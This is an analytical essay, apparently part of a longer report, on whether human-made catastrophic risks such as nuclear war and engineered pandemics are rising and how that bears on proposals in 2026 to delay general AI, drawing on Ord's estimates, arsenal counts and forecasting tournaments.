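# Whether human-made catastrophic risk is rising, and what that means for delaying general AI

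## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and the meaning of delay

Anthropogenic catastrophic risk is the chance that human activity causes a global disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic of an engineered pathogen. Natural risk comes from sources such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases that arise without human help. Both matter to the current dispute over whether to delay general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a human expert. Many researchers think general AI could itself cause a catastrophe, and some want to postpone it while safety research catches up. The other dangers would remain during that time, so evaluating a ten-year delay requires asking what else could go wrong in those years and whether the world's defenses would be better or worse at the end of them.

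The answer depends on which disasters one counts. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord includes in the second category an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible, and authors differ on how large that share must be. Extinction would require far more destruction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that an extinction event would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which people live. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, and it would not count toward the figures for existential risk below.

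### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of getting through the period is then

S = e^(−X).

This notation is slightly simplified from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The exponential appears because each year's hazard applies only to histories that have reached that year. For the same reason, cumulative risk can exceed 1, although a probability cannot.

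If the hazard is constant, X is the yearly rate times the number of years. At 0.1 percent a year, ten years give X = 0.01 and a chance of catastrophe of about 1 percent. A hundred years give X = 0.1 and a chance of about 9.5 percent, a little below the 10 percent we would get by adding the yearly chances. We can also convert a cumulative chance into a yearly rate. A chance of 1 in 6 over a century means a survival probability of 5/6, so X = −ln(5/6) = 0.182, or about 0.18 percent a year.

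Background risk is the hazard from every source other than the one under discussion, which for a delay of general AI means everything except general AI. A delay adds the difference between the background hazard without general AI and the background hazard with it, summed over the period. If the background hazard without general AI is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay adds the full 1 percent only if general AI would remove every other danger on the day it arrived. If general AI would halve those dangers, the delay adds about half a percent. If it would make them worse, for instance by helping more people to engineer a pathogen, postponing it lowers the background risk as well.

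### Why the dispute concerns human-made risk

Natural hazards hardly affect this calculation because the risk they pose is very small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives a ceiling on their combined extinction risk from how long humans have already survived. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high rate makes a long record improbable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. That record would be a million times less likely at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at a rate near zero, and the researchers consider any higher rate almost ruled out. They also use a less strict test, which rejects any rate that makes the record less than a tenth as likely as a near-zero rate would, and this lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applied to the genus *Homo*, which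 has existed for about two million years, the same test gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year.

That last figure amounts to about 1 in 8,700 per century and is the one to compare with human-made risk. But it rests on the milder test and assumes that earlier species of *Homo* faced much the same hazards as modern people. By the strictest figure, the chance of natural extinction could still be as high as 0.7 percent per century.

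A long record of survival may reflect luck, because only a lineage that survived could produce anyone to do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled several ways in which a species might come to make scientific observations. If this happens by a single chance step, the bias shifts their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. A species that was lucky to survive a high extinction rate would still have had to become an observer quickly, so it would see only a short record behind it. This argument fails only if early observers are almost impossible, in the extreme case because the development takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance.

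No comparable record exists for the dangers of the last few generations. The same milder test, applied to the 81 years since 1945, excludes only hazards above about 2.8 percent a year, and a hazard of that size would make extinction more likely than not within 25 years. Survival since Hiroshima is thus compatible with nearly every position that anyone holds on nuclear weapons. (The border between natural and human-made is also less sharp than the terms imply. A disease may arise in nature and spread by air travel.)

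### Ord's estimates

Because the record is so short, people rely on judgment. Ord's book gives an unusually complete set of judgments about the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Most of the figures here come from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary that a researcher working with Convergence Analysis posted under the name MichaelA. The figure for engineered pandemics comes from the summary of an interview with Ord by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

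| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

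Ord's estimates for risks other than AI add up to about 9 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that is a hazard of about 0.09 percent a year, or 0.9 percent over ten years. His overall figure is 1 in 6, and removing AI from it leaves 7.4 percent, or about 0.08 percent a year. The two results differ because the individual estimates are round numbers that do not quite fit the total.

Nuclear war contributes about a ninetieth of the 9 percent. Nearly three fifths comes from the entries for "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which have the least evidence behind them. The "other" entry includes dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments and contamination by microbes from other planets. Some of these risks may also depend on general AI. If advanced nanotechnology would come mainly from AI-driven research, postponing general AI would postpone that danger too, and the background hazard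 during a delay would be lower than 0.09 percent a year.

Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If all of them erred in the same direction, the yearly background hazard could be as low as 0.03 percent or as high as 0.3 percent. Even a factor of 3 seemed too confident to MichaelA, since one may reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude of most of these risks after years of study. That seems right for the largest risks, where no track record or established model constrains the estimate. Ord's total also assumes that humanity will make a serious effort against these risks, and he would roughly double it under business as usual.

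Almost four years after the book came out, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and wrote that "Nuclear risk is up". For pandemics and AI, he described changes in both directions. By his own numbers, the nuclear revision has little effect on the total. Tripling the nuclear risk would raise the total for everything except AI from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, while tripling the risk from engineered pandemics would raise it to 15.6 percent.

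### Three meanings of delay

People use the word "delay" for three policies with quite different effects on these numbers. Here it means postponing general AI while other technology, including narrow AI, continues to develop. The other two are a general slowdown, in which all technology develops more slowly, and stagnation, in which it stops developing permanently.

If technology stagnates, the hazard stays constant, and any constant hazard above zero is eventually fatal. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years and roughly 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Going back to a safer-looking era would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again, and if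 this cycle repeated enough times, some catastrophe would presumably occur.

A general slowdown stretches the timetable but keeps the order of events. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that lasts 30 years at the present speed, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The total risk is then about 3 percent. At half the speed, the stage lasts 60 years and the total risk is nearly 6 percent. This example assumes that the danger comes from having the technology, not from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, on this assumption, moving more slowly along the same path can never reduce cumulative risk.

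They say that this holds only if everything that affects the hazard slows down together, and their counterexample is close to the case of general AI. Let the hazard at time t be the product of two quantities. One is the level of a dangerous technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k. The other represents safety policies and tools, which reduce the hazard as (1 + t)^(−2) on their own schedule. If k is below 1, cumulative risk is finite even over an unlimited future. At k = 1/2, for instance, it is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If k is above 1, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Slowing the dangerous technology alone, while safety keeps to its schedule, can therefore raise the chance of surviving forever from zero to a positive number. This is hard to apply to general AI because AI may affect both quantities. It is a possible source of catastrophe and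 also, many people expect, a source of better vaccines, detection and security.

### The proposals of 2026

The calls to slow AI that gained prominence in 2026 all concern AI alone. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with a count of 1,224 signatures. The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time". They say the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask for a pause now.

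Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In a sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits instead. Anthropic's first steps were to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones and to postpone its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence,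 as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Such a limit would cap capability without specifying how long a delay should last.

Others consider a year or two far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

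At the rate derived from Ord's table, the background hazard is about 0.01 percent over six weeks, 0.09 percent over one year, 0.19 percent over two years and 0.9 percent over a decade. For the reason already given, a delay adds at most this much exposure unless the hazard itself rises during the wait. For the shorter proposed delays, the other dangers would have to be many times greater than Ord thinks to weigh heavily against even a modest reduction in AI risk. For a delay of a decade or more, the background hazard needs closer examination.

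### Level and trend

A yearly rate derived from a century's total is an average, so it does not show whether the hazard is rising or falling. A hazard that starts at 0.2 percent a year and falls by a tenth each year produces a risk of 1.3 percent over ten years and only 2 percent over a century, because most of the risk comes early. One that starts at 0.05 percent and grows by a twentieth each year produces about 0.6 percent over ten years but 73 percent over a century. Someone who looked only at today's level, or only at the coming decade, would misjudge which hazard is the greater threat over the century. The hope that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" depends on the trend in risk, and a high level today neither supports nor refutes it.

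Estimates of a risk can also change when the risk itself does not. Ord lowered his estimate of climate risk for two reasons. First, emissions are heading for the range between the lower two of the four standard pathways, far below the worst one, partly because people acted. Second, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Scientists had learned that the extreme values were improbable all along, not that the planet had become less sensitive. Only the change in emissions gives any reason to expect a lower hazard in ten years than today.

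## Is the risk from nuclear weapons and great-power war rising?

Nuclear war is the oldest of the dangers that would continue during a delay of general AI, but it is hard to observe whether the risk is rising. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so researchers cannot track how often nuclear wars happen. They rely instead on warhead numbers, treaties, close calls, the frequency of other wars, and the opinions of specialists. Warhead numbers are the best measured of these, but they show how much damage the nuclear powers could do and are only indirect evidence of how likely they are to do it.

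### What eighty years without nuclear war establish

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the Second World War, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been e^(−0.8), or 45 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 92 percent. Eighty years without nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, and someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 67 percent. Yet the chance of nuclear war over the next ten years is about 10 percent at the higher rate and 1 percent at the lower.

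The record is even less useful for detecting a trend. The probability of eighty years without war depends only on the cumulative risk, so the record fits equally well with any path of the hazard that has the same total. For example, the cumulative risk is 0.8 whether the annual hazard stayed at 1 percent, fell steadily from 2 percent to zero, or rose steadily from zero to 2 percent. The observed peace is 45 percent likely in all three cases, but the chance of war next year is 1 percent in the first, almost zero in the second and 2 percent in the third.

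Professional forecasters have run into the same difficulty. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people estimated catastrophic risks. Many started from a base rate of zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed too few people to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some used the "rule of three", which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate at about 3/n after n years without an event. For the 81 years since 1945, that limit is 3.7 percent, even looser than the 2.8 percent limit given earlier.

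Survivorship bias complicates the record of natural extinction, but here it applies only to a war that would have left no survivors to observe it. A war that killed ten million people would have left billions of witnesses, so the absence of such a war is some evidence, though weak, that the hazard has not been very high.

### Warheads

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated estimates in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By the beginning of 2026 the total had fallen 83 percent, to about 12,187. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s.

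This total includes retired warheads that await dismantlement. Although the total has been falling, the number of warheads that armed forces could use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the changes by country.

| Usable warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 |
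|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional warheads in this table from SIPRI (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the higher Russian figure partly to a reassessment based on new information, so not all of the increase is real growth. How long the count has been rising and what governments are building are better evidence of growth. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while new ones enter service faster.

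About 4,012 warheads are deployed with missiles and aircraft, around 100 more than a year earlier, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on high alert. The number on alert may matter more than the total for the risk of accidental war, because a warhead in storage cannot be launched within minutes of a false alarm. All nine nuclear states are also modernizing their forces, though some programs are struggling. The replacement for the main American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its projected cost. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and failed another test in 2025. Russia has already fired another new missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. Oreshnik can also carry nuclear warheads, and an adversary who sees such a missile in flight cannot be sure which kind it carries.

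China's nuclear forces are growing fastest. The US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It still has far fewer warheads, and even if it passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have about a quarter as many as either country.

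China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but it may now have up to 34 warheads deployed, and it is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think the purpose is to ensure that China could retaliate after an attack. By the usual logic of deterrence, that should make an enemy less tempted to strike first. But an early-warning system also exposes China to false alarms like those that American and Soviet systems have had.

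The number of warheads is a poor guide to how likely a nuclear war is. The Cuban missile crisis came 24 years before the number peaked. In the early 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were friendlier than at any time since 1945, both sides still had tens of thousands of warheads. The number more directly affects how many people a war would kill, and in that respect the fall since 1986 is a large improvement, even if today's weapons are far more capable than those of the 1950s.

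### After New START

The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and allowed on-site verification, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. The two countries now have no formal arms-limitation agreement for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Some older agreements remain in force, including one from 1971 on reducing the danger of nuclear war, but they address miscalculation and don't limit weapons. Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's caps for a time, but the United States did not accept because it was unwilling to restrict itself while China builds up.

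Accounts differ on whether the two governments reached an informal understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant writes that there are no tacit arrangements. Any such deal would have expired in August.

The expiry did not put new weapons in the field overnight. SIPRI does expect deployments on both sides to rise, mainly because each country can load more warheads onto missiles it already has. The treaty's declarations were also a source of official data, and without them each side must plan with less certain knowledge of the other. (The Federation of American Scientists counts 1,796 deployed strategic warheads for Russia and 1,670 for the United States. These figures exceed the old cap because they include weapons stored at bomber bases.)

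On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

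### Close calls

If wars are too rare to count, one might instead count the times a war nearly happened. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of a Soviet submarine harassed by American destroyers considered firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

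Some participants in the 2022 tournament tried to turn such incidents into a probability by listing them and guessing how likely each was to end in war. The result depends almost entirely on the guess. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 5 percent chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one would do so was 40 percent. If each had a 0.5 percent chance, it was 5 percent. The documents can establish that an officer hesitated, but not how likely he was to decide differently. The number of known incidents per decade also doesn't give a reliable trend, because governments keep some incidents secret and recent ones have had less time to come out.

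A near miss is also ambiguous evidence. During the short conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. This could mean that nuclear states now take greater risks, or that they can fight and still stop. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, found a similar division when they asked specialists how the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon would change their forecasts of catastrophe. About half of the experts would raise their forecasts, while roughly 15 percent of participants would lower them, reasoning that the shock might lead governments to take more care.

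### Has major war become less likely?

A nuclear catastrophe would most likely come from a war between nuclear-armed states, so a lasting decline in major war would be good evidence that the risk is falling. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, and that the absence of war between great powers since the middle of the twentieth century is part of this decline. His proposed causes include trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war.

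Cirillo and Taleb objected in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflict* (2016), which covers two thousand years of wars. War sizes have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few enormous wars account for a large share of all deaths. The average of such a record tends to understate the true average, because the worst possible events have usually not happened yet. Large wars are also so far apart that a gap of seventy years is unremarkable, and they found no trend in the intervals between them. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) reached a compatible result for wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

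This does not show that Pinker is wrong, because a test that needs two centuries of peace to detect a change would miss most real changes. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård examined the whole distribution of battle deaths, rather than the extreme wars alone, and found a shift toward less deadly wars, most probably around 1950.

Whether the long peace between great powers is evidence of lower risk depends on which wars are counted. If wars on the scale of the two world wars happen once or twice a century, an 81-year gap has a probability of 20 to 45 percent and needs no special explanation. But great powers fought each other at least seven times between the start of the Crimean War in 1853 and the end of the Korean War in 1953. At that rate, the probability of no such war in the 73 years since Korea would be below 1 percent. This calculation treats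 wars as independent events and picks its starting date with hindsight, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, it seems likely that great powers have become less willing to start wars with each other, though there is no comparable evidence that a war would stay small once it began.

Bear Braumoeller also found a mixed picture in *Only the Dead* (2019). States began to use force against each other less often after the Cold War ended, but he found that this was not part of a steady decline over two centuries, and that wars had not lost their potential to escalate. Nuclear deterrence may help explain both findings. If fear of nuclear retaliation keeps the peace, wars between great powers are rarer because the worst of them would be much deadlier, and the expected number of deaths could rise or fall.

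The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. Most were civil wars with little bearing on nuclear risk. War between technologically advanced states is more relevant, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a resurgence of it. Since invading Ukraine more than four years ago, Russia has been fighting a country that three other nuclear powers are arming.

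### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can take all of this into account, but the ones here cover different events. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. Participants in the 2022 tournament had made forecasts about smaller and much larger events. The figures below are medians.

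| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people in one event (2022) | 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people within five years (2024) | 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years (2022) | 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| The same | 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people (2022) | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

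The tournament had only 13 nuclear experts, and just four of them answered the question about 1,000 deaths. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 imply that a war that killed a tenth of humanity would lead to extinction about one time in 54, while the experts' imply about one time in 15. Much of that disagreement concerns nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause it, and others doubted that even a global war would. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe over a century falls between the two groups' figures for extinction.

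The experts' 5 percent chance of a war with over ten million deaths by 2045 works out to about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, or from 0.05 to 1 percent a year. As we saw, eighty years of experience is hardly enough to tell which of these rates is right. The superforecasters' medians are also inconsistent between exercises. In 2022 they gave a higher probability to a war that would kill some 800 million people than a different group gave in 2024 to one that would kill ten million, and the extra five years in the earlier question do not account for the difference. Williams and colleagues point out that most evidence for the skill of such forecasters comes from questions that resolve within six months.

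Both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament expected the annual risk of a tenth of humanity dying to stay roughly constant through the century. The experts' median forecasts work out at between 0.11 and 0.12 percent a year whether the period ends in 2030, 2050 or 2100, and the superforecasters' at between 0.05 and 0.06 percent. Participants disagreed about the short term. Some thought the war in Ukraine had made the next two years unusually dangerous, while others saw recency bias in that view.

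Older surveys do not provide a usable trend either, because their questions differ. In 2005, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, but that meant a single attack of any size. Other polls measure mood. The share of American adults who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34 percent in February 2022 to 67 percent two years later, and 40 percent of the strategists who answered the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) expected a world war within a decade.

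The Doomsday Clock is another such judgment. A panel convened by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets it, and *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, a country profile, reports that it now stands at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The panel uses no formula to convert seconds into probabilities, and it also considers climate change, biology and AI. The clock stood at seven minutes in October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis. Its present setting shows that a group of well-informed people is very worried, but it does not measure the risk.

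### A risk that has risen, fallen and risen again

The risk of nuclear war was zero before 1945 and rose as the United States and the Soviet Union built forces that could destroy each other within an hour, with peaks in 1962 and probably in the early 1980s. It then fell, most likely by a large factor, as the Cold War ended, and has probably risen again over the last decade or so. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because arsenals, political hostility and military readiness all declined together. The evidence for the recent rise is growing usable stockpiles, the loss of New START, the emergence of a third leading nuclear power and a long war in Europe. These all suggest a higher risk, but nobody knows how much each adds. We can be fairly confident that the risk is higher than in the late 1990s, but much less confident that it has doubled rather than grown tenfold. Nobody knows whether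 it exceeds the level of the Cold War's worst years.

The fall in risk in the 1990s counts against the idea that technology only adds danger. Governments still knew how to build hydrogen bombs, and the weapons kept improving. The risk fell because governments changed their relations with each other, and to some extent because of better safety mechanisms, which the more optimistic respondents to Williams and colleagues' survey cited. But such a decline may not last, since this one appears to have reversed within a generation.

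It also makes the next ten years hard to extrapolate. The median expert in the survey saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. Combined with the overall median of 5 percent, these figures imply a risk by 2045 of about 11 or 12 percent if the invasion happens and about 3 percent if it does not. Summits between adversaries would leave the median forecast unchanged. The experts thought that six feasible policies, including a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk, but they gave that network only a 15 percent chance of adoption. The nuclear risk could therefore plausibly double or halve during a delay of general AI, for reasons that have little to do with how fast technology advances.

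## Is the risk from engineered pandemics rising?

The risk of an engineered pandemic depends more directly on technology than the risk of nuclear war, which seems to be driven more by politics. Access to materials has been the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2014 book that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research. Clancy (2024) builds on her argument in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adding that advances in AI could lower this barrier dramatically. As methods become cheaper and require less skill, more people can cause the same harm.

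### More people with the means

A simple model separates the parts of the problem:

hazard = N × a × s

Here N is the number of people capable of an attack, a is the yearly chance that any one of them tries, and s is the chance that an attempt causes the disaster in question. (Strictly, the product is the expected number of successful attacks per year, which is almost the same as the probability when both are small.)

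Suppose 100,000 people are capable of engineering a pandemic, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in a given year, and a tenth of attempts succeed. That means an average of one attempt per century and a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attack each year. If a million people become capable and nothing else changes, there is an average of one attempt per decade and the annual risk rises to 1 percent. Defenses that cut the success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would bring the risk back to 0.1 percent. Three independent layers of defense, such as screening of DNA orders, police work and rapid containment of outbreaks, would achieve this if each stopped 54 percent of the attacks that reached it. In practice the layers may not be independent, since an attacker clever enough to get past one has a better chance of getting past the next.

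The trend depends on whether N grows faster than defenses improve. If N grows by 10 percent a year and defenses don't change, an annual hazard of 0.1 percent rises to 0.26 percent after ten years, and the cumulative risk over the decade is 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent. To keep the hazard constant, defenses would have to cut the success rate by about 9 percent every year.

The yearly chance of trying is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it must be very small. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. One explanation is that biological weapons serve almost no one's purposes. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that nobody can aim a virus, and that a group would struggle to vaccinate its own side in secret. Bombs and guns are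 cheaper and more predictable. If this explanation is right, most people who gain the ability will never want to use it, though an easier method might tempt some who would not have considered a harder one.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, has estimated numbers for a more detailed version of this model. He considers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He compares 2025 with a scenario in which AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan.

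| Righetti's central estimates | 2025 | With AI assistance, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90 percent range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–12.75% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are not trained laboratory biologists. Righetti assumes that a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory experience is five times as likely to try as another science graduate, even after he doubles the graduates' rate because an easier method might tempt more of them. The factors also compound: expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if he raises only their chance of trying to one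 in a million, but exceed 100,000 if he raises both.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model also omits governments and larger organizations, which have more resources. The average epidemic in it kills 2.5 million people, about 0.03 percent of humanity, so it provides little evidence about the far larger pandemics that matter for existential risk.

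### The tournament forecasts

The 2022 tournament that produced some of the nuclear forecasts above also asked about much larger pandemics. About half of the participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists. They made forecasts alone, debated them in separate groups and then in mixed ones, and finally read other groups' forecasts and arguments. They could revise their answers at each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. On some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which gives people a reason to think carefully about 2100 without waiting until then for a reward.

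One question was about the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. One percent is now about 80 million people, roughly four times the death toll of COVID-19. A parallel question was about non-engineered pathogens. The table shows the final medians and the yearly rates Clancy derived from them.

| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year, 2023–30 | Per year, 2030–50 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
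|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

To obtain a yearly rate, Clancy first works out the chance of getting through a period, given survival to its start. If P₁ is the forecast for the earlier date and P₂ the forecast for a date n years later, the rate is

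r = 1 − [(1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)]^(1/n).

For the experts, the fraction for 2030 to 2050 is 0.92/0.9878, or 0.931. Subtracting its twentieth root, 0.9965, from 1 gives a rate of 0.35 percent a year.

Both groups therefore expected the hazard from engineered pathogens to rise until mid-century. After 2050, the superforecasters' rate stays almost level, while the experts' rate falls to less than a third of its present value. The superforecasters also expected engineered pathogens to overtake other pathogens as a cause of such pandemics, since their rate for non-engineered pathogens declines throughout.

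Clancy calls this weak evidence of a trend. Most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity. Another reason for caution is that the experts' figures for non-engineered pathogens rise and fall in much the same way, which cheaper genetic engineering would not explain. The experts may have expected other changes to affect both kinds of pandemic, or people who had already given a high figure for 2050 may have been reluctant to add much more for 2100. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so perhaps no participant expected the whole path.

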